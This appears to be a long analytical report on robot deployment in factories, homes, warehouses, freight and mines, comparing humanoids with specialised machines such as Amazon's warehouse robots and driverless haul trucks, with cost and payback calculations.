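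Robots in public places can need a lot of attention from operators. In September AgiBot announced that more than 300 of its robots would perform, guide visitors and answer questions at AgiBot's largest site, a theme park and its hotels in Zhuhai, in southern China. One operator looks after every three robots, according to HK01's *智元推具身智能項目 逾300部人形機械人進駐樂園* (2026), or about 100 operators in total. AgiBot wants one operator for ten robots but expects to keep the current ratio for some time. During the launch some robots responded slowly in the noise, and one fell during a staged fight and didn't get up. AgiBot said it had only a month between signing the contract and opening, and was still adjusting the system.

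None of this work produces capital goods. The tablets, seat belts, coffee and theme-park shows are all for consumers, and the G2's next big customer will use the robot to test smartphones.

### How a robot learns a task

Engineers call the software that chooses a robot's movements a policy. A learned policy is a neural network that works out the movements from what the robot senses, in a loop:

1. The robot's cameras take pictures, and its joints report their positions. Some robots also measure force. The policy receives all this with an instruction such as "put the towel in the basket".
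2. The network turns the pictures, the words and the joint readings into lists of numbers and combines them.
3. It outputs a short run of movements, usually as target positions for each joint and the gripper over the next second or so.
4. The robot carries out some of those movements, takes new pictures and starts again.

Because the robot keeps looking, it can adjust when an object isn't quite where it was last time. 24 Chasa reports that the G2 copes with tablets up to a centimetre out of place.

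The most direct way to train a policy is to record people steering the robot through the task by remote control. The recording pairs what the robot sensed at each moment, *o*, with the person's chosen movement, *a*. Training adjusts the policy, a network π, so that its movement, π(*o*, instruction), is as close as possible to *a*, for example by minimising the average squared difference between them.

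The demonstrations that a policy copies mostly show a task going well. If a small error takes the gripper somewhere no person ever steered it, the policy has no example to copy, so its next movement is likely to be worse. If the robot can't recover, it stays off course for the rest of the task. When errors are rare, doubling the length of a task roughly quadruples the number of movements the robot makes while off course, because it has twice as many chances to make an error and, on average, twice as much time left after one. Developers therefore also record people rescuing the robot from mistakes.

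Remote-controlled demonstrations are slow to collect because each hour of data takes a person and a robot an hour to record. In May a training centre opened in Cixi, an industrial city in Zhejiang province, with 40 robots and mock workplaces from nine local industries. Xinhua reports that it should produce a little over 90 hours of useful training data a day once it is fully running, or less than two and a half hours per robot. That is about 33,000 hours a year. AgiBot has published a million hours of data this year, according to Leitech. Collecting that much in a year would take about 30 such centres. AgiBot's chief technology officer, Peng Zhihui, says robot models still have a thousand to a hundred thousand times less data than language models.

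Video of people doing tasks is much easier to get than robot demonstrations. But video doesn't record joint positions or grip force, and a robot's hand is built differently from a person's. Developers therefore use video mainly for pretraining, an early stage in which the network learns how objects behave and in what order people do things. They then fine-tune the network on a smaller set of demonstrations from the robot itself.

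Ai Wen, a project director at AgiBot, told 每经网 that data collected from people fits a humanlike body better than an ordinary robot arm, whose joints and sensors are arranged quite differently. This is one argument for building robots in human shape. Ai also compared the present state of robot "brains" to GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series, and blamed the shortage of data.

In the last stage, the robot practices the task in simulation or at a real station, and training makes the actions that worked more likely. AgiBot used simulation and reinforcement learning at Longcheer, and ZhaoFeng's robots needed about 15,000 practice grasps. Practice can teach things that demonstrations don't, such as how a tablet feels when it has missed its slot, but it takes up time on a robot and often on a production line.

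A policy still needs specialists to get through these stages. Li Long, who runs Longcheer's robotics business, told Zhang that a robot still can't learn a new task from seeing it once, and that algorithm engineers have to do the training for every new application. Generalist announced its single-demonstration model two months later, so this may have improved.

### Household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes

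Figure, the maker of BMW's humanoids, published a test in September that isolates the effect of pretraining on human behaviour. Its robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes where they had never trained. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. Market Business News reports that the new model, Helix 2.5, succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model without the pretraining.

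The pretraining used Index, Figure's dataset of human behaviour. Figure gave both models the same task-specific training under otherwise identical conditions, so the 47-point gap should come from Index. Even with as few as 30 trials per model, chance would almost never produce a gap that large. But Figure ran the test itself, on tasks it chose.

The robots had already trained on these tasks in other places, so the test measures only how well they transfer to new homes. This is probably one reason they scored much higher than the models RoboColosseum tested without task-specific training. Figure's result suggests that a company could teach its robots a task once and then have them do it in many homes, without sending engineers to each. Physical Intelligence's robot did about as well, with a 52% success rate on its household challenges.

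At a 56% success rate, the robot would leave nearly half of the beds for someone else to finish. A person would also have to check every room, and checking a towel takes about as long as folding it. Figure says it hasn't solved general humanoid robotics.

Some companies plan to sell home robots before success rates improve and to have people help the robots in the meantime. 1X is taking orders for its NEO robot at $20,000, or $499 a month. NEO will arrive with basic autonomy, and its owner can book a remote expert to supervise it through harder or unfamiliar tasks.

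### Sewing pieces that stretch and slip

Fabric is difficult for robots to handle because it changes shape when they touch it. Aitu, a sewing-technology company in Zhejiang, is testing robots at three Chinese clothing manufacturers. The robots feed cloth to automatic sewing machines, position it for machines that attach pockets, and load and unload presses. Each job starts with the robot lifting a single piece of cloth from a stack. It has to grip the piece firmly enough to hold it without distorting it.

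Aitu reports that its success rate at separating the pieces is 97%, and that more than 98% of the resulting sewing meets its quality standards. If failures at the two steps are independent, about one piece in 20 fails at one or the other. Both figures are for one type of garment and one type of fabric. The company's general manager, Lou Lingtong, told Xinhua that adapting to unfamiliar materials is a key problem the industry still has to solve.

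The robots are also slow. At a trade fair in May, a reporter for 潮新闻 watched one take ten seconds just to bring a piece of cloth to the table. Aitu's chief executive said the robot was 20 to 30% as efficient as a worker and needed different hands for different steps. Yet in July the company estimated that the robot could pay for itself in about 18 months at its current efficiency.

Those two claims are hard to reconcile unless the robot is very cheap. A robot working 168 hours a week at a quarter of human speed does as much as a person working 42 hours, so it replaces one worker at best. If a garment worker costs 70,000 yuan a year, the amount implied by Leitech's figures for electronics, the robot saves at most about 105,000 yuan (roughly $15,000) in 18 months. It would have to cost less than that, including installation, spare hands and the person who deals with every twentieth piece. The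 robot may have become faster between May and July, or Aitu may expect to sell it at a very low price. The company hasn't published the calculation.

A factory that can't hire may still want a slow robot, because the robot adds output if it keeps a sewing machine running that would otherwise stand idle. Lou says that far more garment workers retire or leave each year than robots currently replace, and that factories can't persuade people to stay. The robot still has to feed the machine fast enough to be worth the floor space.

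Aitu's long-term aim is a robot that can do every step, including the sewing, with one pair of hands. Its chief executive expects humanoids to take at least ten years to replace people completely in clothing production.

### The price of each new task

AgiBot has published more than most companies about how long it takes to set up a robot. The table gives its claims, as reported by the Shanghai Municipal Government and Leitech.

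| Change | Time claimed |
| --- | --- |
| First station at Longcheer | about four months |
| Another station doing the same job | one to two weeks |
| Reconfiguring the line and retraining | up to four hours |
| Recalibrating the robot to its surroundings | as little as 15 minutes |
| A different task, such as fitting speakers | unpublished |

In its April announcement, AgiBot also put the time to integrate the robots into the production line at 36 hours. That probably counts only the final installation, since Longcheer's Li Long describes four months of work in the same announcement.

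The drop from four months to a week or two is progress, but it comes from copying a job the engineers have already finished. The software, QR codes, test machines and communication protocols are all the same. The four hours of retraining probably covers changes like a new tablet model.

A rough calculation shows why the number of identical stations matters. It assumes that five engineers do the setup and that each costs 5,000 yuan a week. It uses Leitech's saving of 140,000 yuan a year per robot and ignores all other costs.

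| Robots doing the same job | Setup cost per robot (calculated) | Wage savings needed to cover it (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 425,000 yuan | about 3 years |
| 8 | 86,000 yuan | about 7 months |
| 100 | 41,000 yuan | about 3.5 months |

For 100 robots, nearly all of the remaining cost comes from the week and a half at each station, so making the first station easier would hardly help, and a large factory should care more about cutting that week and a half to a day. A small workshop with one robot should care more about making the first station easier. If a robot costs three years of wages to teach, it isn't general-purpose in any useful sense, whatever its body can do.

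A robot has to be set up again each time it moves to a new job. If a factory gives a robot a new job every six months and each job takes four months to set up, the robot spends four of every six months in training. If other robots had already been trained on those jobs, it would lose only a week or two each time.

Some of this training also happens out of public view. When a reporter from 潮新闻 followed up on humanoids that had trained at a factory of the carmaker Zeekr, the robots had gone back to the laboratory for more adjustment. The reporter had asked several times since last year to visit manufacturers that use humanoids, and those that refused usually said the robots were back in the lab.

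The cost of new tasks may already limit sales more than the supply of robots does. AgiBot's head of supply chain said in July that the main obstacle to wide adoption was finding enough jobs that make commercial sense, not manufacturing capacity. The company expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026. In June it forecast that it would deliver more than 1,000 by the end of the year across chipmaking, car parts, warehousing and commercial services, according to Zhang.

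AgiBot's next project should help show how much of the four months of work must be repeated for a new customer. Lens Technology, a Chinese supplier of phone parts, plans to use dozens of G2s to load smartphones into test machines. The job closely resembles the one at Longcheer, but the factory, products and test equipment are different. If the first station at Lens takes a couple of weeks, AgiBot can sell what it learned in Nanchang to other electronics factories. Another four months would mean that each new customer needs its own team of engineers.

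## Warehouses and freight: many specialised robots, few general ones

Teaching a robot a job costs less per robot when many robots do that job. Amazon has more than a million robots in its warehouses, and no organisation has more, according to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026). Nearly every one does a single kind of task. Humanoids have moved containers and sorted parcels at only a few sites.

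### What Amazon's million robots do

Scott Dresser, a vice-president at Amazon Robotics, told Ars Technica in October 2026 that most of the company's robots transport things and only a few thousand are arms that can pick up a product or package, according to Huxiu. So fewer than one in a hundred of the robots handles goods directly.

The fleet dates from 2012, when Amazon bought Kiva Systems. Kiva's low, wheeled robots drive under a set of shelves, lift it and carry it to a worker, who no longer has to walk the aisles. Because the robots move whole sets of shelves, they avoid the hardest part of warehouse work, recognising and grasping individual items, which people still do.

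Later models work on the same principle and are cheaper to build. Hercules, which reached European warehouses in 2017, carries about 567 kilograms and has half as many parts as its predecessor. Amazon also says that DeepFleet, its software for directing robot traffic, cut the fleet's travel time by 10%.

| Robot | Job |
| --- | --- |
| Hercules, Titan | Carry shelves of goods to workers |
| Proteus | Moves goods in areas where people also walk |
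| Robin | Lifts single packages out of a pile with suction cups |
| Cardinal | Packs parcels of up to 50 pounds into wheeled carts |
| Sparrow | Combines part-empty containers of products |
| Vulcan | Stocks and picks from shelves, using force sensors |

Small improvements matter more in a fleet this size than in a warehouse with one arm. Robin's arms handled up to five million packages a day in 2023, according to Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023), in *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success*. Amazon compared two ways of choosing which package to grab next, using each for about 1.16 million picks. Its best hand-written rules succeeded 92.28% of the time, and software that had learned from past picks succeeded 93.73%. At five million packages a day, the learned software would prevent about 72,000 failed picks.

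### Stocking shelves almost as fast as people

Putting goods onto shelves is much harder than carrying the shelves. Amazon's fabric shelving has small bins full of unrelated products, with elastic bands across the front to stop things falling out. Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025), in *Stow*, describe how Amazon automated the job:

1. A person takes products out of a container, checks them for damage and puts suitable ones on a conveyor. A rack beside each robot holds up to 32 of them.
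2. Cameras photograph the bins, and software estimates how much space the robot could make in each. It then picks a product and a bin that should fit together.
3. One machine turns the product to the right angle while another pulls the elastic bands aside.
4. An arm pushes the bin's contents over with a thin aluminium plank. Small conveyor belts inside its gripper then feed the product into the gap.
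5. If the arm feels that there isn't enough room, it keeps hold of the product and sends it back to the rack.

In March 2025 the robots stocked 224 items an hour and people on the same floor stocked 243, an output ratio of 0.92. That is more than double the ratio that makers of factory humanoids usually report. The robot that won Amazon's 2016 picking contest picked about 100 items an hour, compared with 400 for a person, according to *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016).

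The robots got this close to human speed with a success rate of only 86% over 100,000 attempts. About two-thirds of the failures wasted only a cycle of 18 to 20 seconds, because the arm kept the product and could try again later. But about 5% of attempts ended badly, usually with something on the floor, and one in 400 damaged a product. Hudson and colleagues say damage must be very rare for the system to be commercially viable.

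The robots save more labour than one would expect from the output ratio. One person feeds three robots, which together stock 672 items an hour, so an hour of human work puts away nearly three times as much as it does by hand. But each robot drops about ten items an hour at these rates. If each dropped item takes a minute to sort out, the three robots need another half-hour of human work per hour. An hour of human work then puts away a little under twice as much as by hand, not counting repairs.

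A person stocking a bin holds back the bands and the other products with one hand and inserts the new product with the other. Amazon gave each of these jobs to a separate machine. Hudson and colleagues say they preferred specialised manipulators to fewer, more general ones because the machines can work at the same time and each is more reliable. People are still faster at rearranging a bin, but the system makes up the time by holding the next product ready and opening the bands while the arm is still moving. A humanoid that copied a person's movements would lose these advantages.

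Amazon's workers place items on shelves more than 14 billion times a year. At 243 items an hour, that comes to about 29,000 full-time jobs. About 6,900 Vulcan robots running 20 hours a day could do the 80% of this work that the system is meant to cover. Amazon's trial in Spokane, Washington, grew from six robots to 30 in 2025 (Leonida, 2025, *Amazon’s Vulcan Robot is Set to Revolutionize Order Fulfillment*). Thirty robots could do about a third of 1% of all the stocking. Dresser expects to expand Vulcan's use in 2027.

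### Picking one product out of a full bin

The version of Vulcan that picks goods for customers is less capable than the one that stocks shelves. It has to find a particular product, often behind others, and pull it out without dragging other items along. Park, Kulick and colleagues tested it on real orders for six months in a working warehouse (*Vulcan Pick*).

Amazon's software screened requests using photographs of the bins and sent the robot only those it seemed able to handle. The robot received 6,561 requests between January and March 2025. It declined about a fifth on arrival, mostly because it couldn't identify the product, couldn't reach it safely or found other goods in the way. It attempted 5,157 and succeeded with 4,690, which is 91% of its attempts and 71% of the requests it received.

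Park and colleagues want the robot to take up to 80% of customer requests. If the software sent it that many and it completed 71% of them, people would still pick about 43% of all requests. Some of those would also take longer, because a mobile robot has to carry the shelf from the picking robot's station to a person's. Park and colleagues warn that these extra trips could cause congestion.

The early station was also slow. It ran six hours each weekday for six months and handled about 12,000 requests, or roughly 15 an hour. Software faults and broken suction cups interrupted it, and the team was still testing, so this pace is a poor guide to its top speed.

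The photographs helped the robot more than any improvement to its gripper. They cut the share of requests for which it couldn't plan a pick from more than 60% to less than 20%. Amazon can let a robot skip requests because people at other stations can handle them. A shop with one robot and one shop assistant would be much less able to do this.

### Costs, jobs and injuries

Amazon's most automated warehouse opened in Shreveport, Louisiana, in late 2024 with eight kinds of robot. Amazon says the warehouse's storage system, Sequoia, holds more than 30 million items and that robots bring them to people at workstations.

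Amazon's Shreveport site needs 30% more maintenance and engineering staff, according to Automated Warehouse's *Amazon deploys 1 millionth robot, launches new AI foundation model*. These workers are a small part of any warehouse's staff, so the site could still employ fewer people overall.

Outside figures on Amazon's workforce are hard to interpret. The Wall Street Journal calculated that Amazon had about 670 employees per site in 2024, the fewest in at least 16 years, and that packages shipped per employee rose from 175 a year to nearly 3,870 over a decade, as GeekWire reports. The figure of 175 packages a year is less than one per working day, too low to reflect warehouse productivity. Amazon used to leave much of its delivery to outside carriers, and taking over that work would greatly raise the count even without robots.

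Internal documents obtained by The New York Times provide the best evidence of what Amazon expects to save. According to Fortune (2025), they include plans to avoid more than 160,000 American hires by 2027 and save about 30 cents on each item that Amazon picks, packs and delivers. These figures are forecasts. *Long-Term Employment Outlook for Amazon Employees in the Robot Era* (Business News This Week) reports Amazon's reply that the documents were out of context and reflected one team's ideas.

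Tye Brady, Amazon's chief roboticist, told Fortune in 2025 that a warehouse with 1,000 employees could still have 1,000 or more as robots spread, because it would process more orders and people would still have to deal with errors. His prediction can be true even if the Times documents are accurate. If robots let each employee handle 25% more orders and orders also grow by 25%, the warehouse keeps all 1,000 jobs, and Amazon avoids hiring the 250 more people it would otherwise have needed.

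Warehouse robots seem to reduce severe injuries but increase less severe ones. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared Amazon's robotic and conventional warehouses, partly using records from 2016 to 2019. The robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more of the less severe kind, such as strains, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots*. At those rates, total injuries rise unless more than about two-thirds were originally severe. The researchers found evidence that a faster pace of work contributed. When robots bring shelves to workers, the workers lose the short rest they used to get from walking.

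The study can't prove that robots caused the difference, and it predates most of the robotic arms. But according to Infobae, Senator Bernie Sanders cited internal company data in a letter to Amazon's chief executive showing injury rates 28% higher at sites with robots. Amazon disputes the criticism and says its recordable injury rate fell by 43% between 2019 and 2025. That figure covers the whole company, so it doesn't show whether robotic sites are safer than the others.

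Amazon also abandons robots that don't work out. In October 2025 it unveiled Blue Jay, a system that coordinated several arms (Greenawalt, 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology*). By late February 2026 Amazon had stopped using it, though the company says it will use the underlying technology elsewhere. A company with a single warehouse would struggle to absorb such a loss.

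Amazon expects to more than double its number of robot arms in 2026 and is building factories in Austin, Texas, and Greenwood, Indiana, to make more robots. The Indiana plant will cost more than $100 million and should open by 2028, according to Spider's Web's *W Amazonie pracuje już milion robotów i 1,6 mln ludzi. Na razie* (2026). The warehouse robots therefore help to fund the production of more robots, but they don't build them.

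### Humanoids moving totes and parcels

GXO, a logistics company, runs a warehouse for the clothing brand Spanx in Flowery Branch, Georgia. In June 2024 it signed a multi-year contract to use Agility's humanoid robot, Digit, there. GXO pays a regular fee for the robots instead of buying them. Digit lifts totes (plastic containers of goods) off small wheeled robots and sets them on a conveyor, linking machines that weren't designed to work together.

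Agility announced in November 2025 that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes at the site. If the count began with the contract, that is about 270 totes per working day. A person moving only one tote a minute could do that in four and a half hours.

The companies didn't announce the contract's price, but we can estimate the cost roughly from Agility's purchase terms. Spread over five years, they come to $80,000 a year for each Digit, or about $113,000 for the 17 months. One robot would have cost about $1.13 per tote, and a larger fleet would have cost more for each one. The slow worker in this example, at $30 an hour, costs 50 cents per tote. Digit's cost per tote would have been much lower if GXO had given it more totes to move, but we can't tell from the total number of totes whether the robot or the warehouse set the pace.

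Figure's humanoids have done a job closer to Robin's, picking parcels from a pile and laying them on a conveyor with the label facing the scanner. In June 2025 the company released an hour of uncut video in which a robot took an average of 4.05 seconds per parcel and placed the label correctly about 95% of the time. At that rate it would handle about 890 parcels an hour, about 44 of them with the label the wrong way round. That is roughly three-quarters of the 1,200 an hour that Robotera's machines and skilled workers reach in Shenzhen.

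Figure livestreamed its robots sorting packages in May 2026. A company can't edit failures out of a livestream, but remote operators and standby engineers may be off camera. A parcel company needs to know about both to work out the cost.

### Trucks without drivers

A driverless truck is a specialised machine too, like the ones already used in mines. On public roads it drives only the long, simple part of a journey. People still load it, inspect it and usually drive the goods to and from the highway.

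In spring 2025 the American company Aurora began carrying freight for paying customers between Dallas and Houston in driverless trucks. A few weeks later it put an observer in the driver's seat at the request of the trucks' manufacturer, Paccar. The observer didn't drive, but Aurora was still paying for a person in the cab. By October 2025 it reported 100,000 driverless miles on public roads and had added a route between Fort Worth and El Paso. A long-haul driver covers very roughly 100,000 miles a year, so in its first six months the service did the work of about two drivers.

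On the longer route, driverless trucks could add capacity as well as save wages. American rules limit a truck driver to 11 hours of driving per shift, which is about 600 miles at an average of 55 miles an hour. A truck that could run for 20 hours at that speed would cover 1,100 miles and carry nearly twice as much freight, as long as there was enough freight at both ends and someone to load it.

### When a general robot could win

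Specialised machines are expensive to develop and to install but cheap to run, so they suit businesses that handle huge volumes. The 30 cents per item in Amazon's internal documents gives a sense of how huge. Suppose that automating a warehouse costs $50 million and saves 30 cents on every item:

| Items a year | Saving a year (calculated) | Payback time (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million | $30 million | 1.7 years |
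| 10 million | $3 million | 17 years |
| 1 million | $300,000 | 167 years |

The $50 million is an assumption, and the 30 cents includes savings on delivery, so a warehouse alone would save less. A smaller building would need fewer machines, but the engineering, software and integration wouldn't shrink in proportion. A general-purpose robot should have the advantage there, because its engineering is already done and an operator can start with one machine in an ordinary building.

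Digit costs $80,000 a year, so to break even it has to replace about 2,700 hours of $30-an-hour labour annually, more than one full-time worker provides. If it works at half a person's speed, it has to run for 103 hours a week. Small warehouses often run a single shift, so sites with too little volume for specialised machines also have too little work for a humanoid. Cheaper hardware would only partly solve this. Even if Agility gave the robot away, the $36,000 yearly charge for software and maintenance would require 46 hours a week at half speed.

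A warehouse could get around this by using one robot for several jobs, such as unloading in the morning and packing in the afternoon. That is the best argument for general-purpose robots in logistics, and it depends on how much it costs to switch them between jobs. Digit's record at GXO comes from one repetitive job, so it doesn't test the argument.

The variety of goods in a warehouse is a weaker reason to choose a general robot than it seems. A single Amazon warehouse stocks more than a million different products, and Amazon designed its shelf-stocking robot to handle 80% of them with one gripper. Amazon's Robin robot picks up packages of all shapes with suction cups. These machines fail mostly because of how the goods are arranged, such as when one product is wedged behind two others, and a humanoid would face the same obstruction.

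A stronger reason to use general-purpose robots is that some companies can't redesign their buildings, but specialised machines are getting easier to fit into existing ones. Vulcan's picking station takes up the same floor space as a person's, though it relies on the mobile shelving that Amazon already had. Smaller firms can buy modular systems such as Skypods, robots that climb shelving up to 12 metres high and fetch crates, and add more as they grow. The retailers Carrefour, Gap and Uniqlo use Skypods, according to The Economist's *New robots—smarter and faster—are taking over warehouses*. These robots move fast enough to hurt someone, so they usually need a closed area, which a cramped stockroom where people walk everywhere can't provide.

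Specialised machines can also use the software that makes humanoids general. Sparrow already runs on foundation models (large neural networks trained on broad data), so engineers don't have to write rules for every product. In June 2026 Amazon unveiled a mobile robot that responds to conversational instructions, part of a €10 billion investment in its European warehouses, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026). Park and colleagues found that learned policies could match Vulcan's hand-written movements in early tests on real robots. Better robot software will therefore help humanoids less than their makers hope, because it will also improve the wheeled carriers and fixed arms that compete with them.

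## Mines: driverless haul trucks and the work left to people

Mines can close their roads to the public, so they used driverless trucks long before Aurora hauled freight with them in Texas. Komatsu, a Japanese maker of heavy equipment, introduced the first commercial system in 2008. Its customers have since moved more than 11.5 billion tonnes of material with it, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Mining giant Komatsu reaches 1,000th autonomous haul truck*. Driverless trucks aren't general-purpose robots, but mines have used them long enough to show how much output rises when machines take over one step of production.

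### How a driverless truck works

In an open pit, a shovel loads blasted rock or coal into a truck, which hauls it to a crusher or a waste dump and comes back for more. Without drivers, the cycle works roughly like this:

1. The mine keeps a digital map of its roads, loading areas and dumps, and updates it as the pit changes shape.
2. Central dispatch software tells each truck which shovel to go to and which route to take.
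3. The truck finds its position by satellite and follows the route, with a computer controlling the steering, throttle and brakes.
4. Cameras, radar or laser sensors watch the road, and the truck slows or stops for an obstacle.
5. Manned vehicles nearby transmit their positions so that the software can keep trucks away from them. Staff keep everyone else out.
6. The truck takes its load from the shovel, tips it at the dump and gets its next trip from dispatch.

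The trucks at Roy Hill, an iron-ore mine in Western Australia, exchange data with a control centre about 1,100 kilometres away in Perth, according to Epiroc (2025), the Swedish company that supplies the system.

Satellite positioning can be a weak point. At a mine on the Chinese island of Hainan, disturbances in the upper atmosphere degrade the signal for several hours every day, and the Chinese supplier EACON had to adapt its trucks to cope, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Dispatch is hard too, because a truck sent to a busy shovel has to queue. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Real-time scheduling method for unmanned mining trucks in open-pit mines* that most methods predict the wait only from trucks already on their way to the shovel.

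Chinese suppliers also run driverless trucks alongside manned ones, so a mine can convert a few at a time. EACON's rival CiDi has 56 driverless trucks working among about 500 manned trucks at one site, according to Mining Digital's *CiDi Eyes Overseas Expansion for Autonomous Mining*.

The trucks need very little supervision, if the suppliers' figures are right. CiDi's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) claims that one operator can oversee 100 trucks, with at most five minutes of intervention in 24 hours. Even if that means five minutes for each truck, the fleet would need only about eight hours of intervention a day. By comparison, AgiBot's theme-park robots need one operator for every three robots.

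### Roy Hill's 78 trucks

Roy Hill began running driverless trucks in July 2021, and its owner, Hancock Iron Ore, has now converted 78. The trucks had moved more than 500 million tonnes by November 2026, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026). The first 100 million tonnes took more than three years, and the latest 100 million took five months. Much of that acceleration presumably comes from converting more trucks, so it doesn't show that each truck got faster.

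At the latest pace, a truck moves about 8,400 tonnes a day. Based on the totals in Epiroc's *LinkOA delivers at scale* (2026), a cycle averages 250 tonnes and just under six kilometres, so each truck completes about 34 cycles a day, or one every 43 minutes. We can't tell from these figures whether a manned truck would have moved less.

Driverless trucks should be more productive partly because they don't stop for meals or shift changes. If those stops take an hour out of every 12-hour shift, removing them gives each truck up to 730 more working hours a year, an increase of about 9%. Like trucks with drivers, they still stop for fuel and repairs.

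Savings on drivers may repay the cost of converting a haul truck within a few years. In 2023 Epiroc booked an order worth about US$46 million to convert some of the 96 trucks then planned, according to KHL's *Epiroc wins order for world's largest single autonomous mine*. Since the order didn't cover all 96, the cost per truck was higher than the $480,000 that an even split would give. A truck that runs around the clock needs about 4.2 drivers. If each costs $100,000 a year, conversion saves about $420,000 a year per truck. It would pay for itself in a little over a year at $480,000 per truck, or a little over two years at double that price. This estimate leaves out the cost of the control centre and its staff, but also the value of the extra hours a driverless truck can work.

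The other big Pilbara miners have larger fleets. In July 2025 BHP had 360 driverless trucks worldwide and Rio Tinto had 305, according to Mining Technology. Fortescue has 190 at its Pilbara mines, according to AusIMM, the Australasian mining institute.

### China's coal mines

Most of the world's driverless mining trucks are now in China. The table combines the latest count by the research firm GlobalData, from *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026), with its earlier counts, which Mining Technology published. Dashes mark missing figures.

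| | May 2022 | July 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World | 1,068 | 2,080 | 3,832 | 5,684 |
| China | 69 | 562 | 2,090 | 3,843 |
| Australia | 706 | 927 | 1,024 | – |
| Canada | 177 | – | 344 | – |
| Chile | 33 | – | 208 | – |

China accounted for about 95% of the driverless haul trucks added in the year to July 2026. In 2025 Mining Technology forecast that the world total would approach 5,000 by the end of 2030, but the total passed 5,000 within a year.

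GlobalData's count for China is probably too low, even though it includes trucks that could run without a driver but don't yet. EACON alone had more than 3,100 active trucks at the end of June, and CiDi had delivered or was delivering over 1,500 by February. EACON estimates that China has about 6,000. It has an interest in making the market look big, but its estimate fits the coal industry's figures. China Energy News (2026) reported in January that more than 4,000 trucks were running at the end of 2025, and EACON thinks mines added about 1,500 in the next six months.

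Counting trucks overstates China's lead, because many Chinese trucks are much smaller. EACON's fleet moved 308 million cubic metres of material in 2025, according to J-Stories. If we take its mid-year fleet of 1,600 as the average and assume two tonnes per cubic metre, each truck moved about 385,000 tonnes. A Roy Hill truck at its latest pace moves about 3.1 million tonnes a year, about eight times as much.

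Chinese mines and suppliers report output ratios close to 1:

| Source of the claim | Output compared with manned trucks |
| --- | --- |
| Huolinhe South coal mine | 98% |
| CiDi, certified by China's metrology institute in 2022 | 104% |
| Jiangjun Gobi No. 2 coal mine | 107% |
| Yimin coal mine | 120% |

The Yimin figure comes from Huaneng, the state power company that developed the trucks and runs the mine. The mine's 100 electric trucks have no cabs. According to Huanqiu, Huaneng says they move a cubic metre for no more than an outside contractor would charge. The trucks at Huolinhe also use 20 to 30% less fuel.

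China Energy News reports that driverless trucks at the Jiangjun Gobi mine finish each trip in 35% less time. That should allow 54% more trips, yet the mine claims only 7% more output. The trucks may be spending the saved time in queues, or the two figures may use different baselines.

The main saving is in drivers. If China's 6,000 driverless trucks run around the clock, they do the work of about 25,000 people. That is probably more work than all the humanoids in the world's factories do. Most of those humanoids run for fewer hours and at a fraction of human speed.

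The suppliers still lose money. CiDi lost 1.02 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 885 million, partly because of share awards to staff. EACON lost 189 million yuan in the first half of 2026. Both companies earn a gross profit, meaning their revenue exceeds the direct cost of what they supply. EACON's gross margin rose from 1.7% to 18.9% in a year, but it spends more on research than it earns in gross profit.

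Government policy has also sped up adoption. Official guidance set a target for robots to take over at least 30% of dangerous and heavy coal-mining jobs by 2026, and in June the mine safety regulator told large mines to keep automating. So some Chinese mines may be adding driverless trucks without expecting a quick payback.

### Why adoption took so long

Komatsu took 18 years to reach 1,000 driverless haul trucks. Autonomous, autonomous-ready and remote-controlled machines make up only 4.2% of key mining equipment, according to an estimate reported by Mining Technology and based on GlobalData's reports.

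Mine size explains much of this. A mine has to pay for a communications network, a control room, mapping and safety tests regardless of how many trucks it has. The table uses assumed costs of $20 million for these and $480,000 to convert each truck, and an assumed saving of $420,000 per truck each year.

| Trucks | Total cost | Saving a year | Payback time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 78 | $57 million | $33 million | 1.8 years |
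| 20 | $30 million | $8.4 million | 3.5 years |
| 6 | $23 million | $2.5 million | 9 years |

China Energy News reports that smaller Chinese mines invest too little in automation and wait a long time for payback. Quarry layouts vary more than those of big surface mines, which Epiroc says has traditionally limited automation. The cement and aggregates company Heidelberg Materials aims to have around 30 driverless vehicles in 2026 and more than 100 by the end of 2028.

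Suppliers are trying to cut the fixed costs. EACON has run trucks over public 4G networks, so a mine doesn't have to build its own 5G network, and has reduced the road width its trucks need by more than 20%. EACON's *Autonomous Retrofitted HD1500 Fleet Begins Day-Shift Autonomous Operations in Western Australia* (2026) describes a project that converted just six trucks at a gold mine and used the existing roads. But in July the trucks ran without drivers only on the day shift, so the mine still had to pay for drivers at night.

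The long life of haul trucks also slows the switch to driverless ones. A large truck can last ten years or more, and a company that has just bought a manned fleet has little reason to scrap it. If trucks last 12 years and a mine goes driverless only as it replaces them, it converts a twelfth of the fleet each year. Fortescue is switching by replacing its trucks, with 360 battery-electric driverless ones due from the manufacturer Liebherr between 2025 and 2030.

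Converting existing trucks avoids the wait for new ones, but it also takes time. KHL reported that the Roy Hill project would run until 2024, and Epiroc did not announce that the mine was fully autonomous until October 2025. A mine with several makes of truck also needs a system that works with all of them. Epiroc built its system to do this, but China still lacks common standards for communication between platforms.

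### Digging, blasting and repairs

Hauling is only part of the work in a mine. *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* (Evans, 2026) describes mine operators redefining jobs and retraining workers as driverless fleets spread.

Automation has progressed most on jobs that resemble hauling. Fortescue has ordered A$350 million of autonomous electric drills, which bore the holes for explosives. Komatsu sells driverless water trucks, which help maintain the haul roads. Digging is harder to automate because the shovel has to adjust as the rock shifts. CiDi has fitted out partly automated excavators in Australia, according to Reuters' *China's CiDi eyes overseas sales of autonomous mining machines this year* (2026). Construction firms are trying similar machines on building sites.

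People still do most of the work of loading explosives into blast holes. CiDi is developing a robot for this but hasn't put it on the market.

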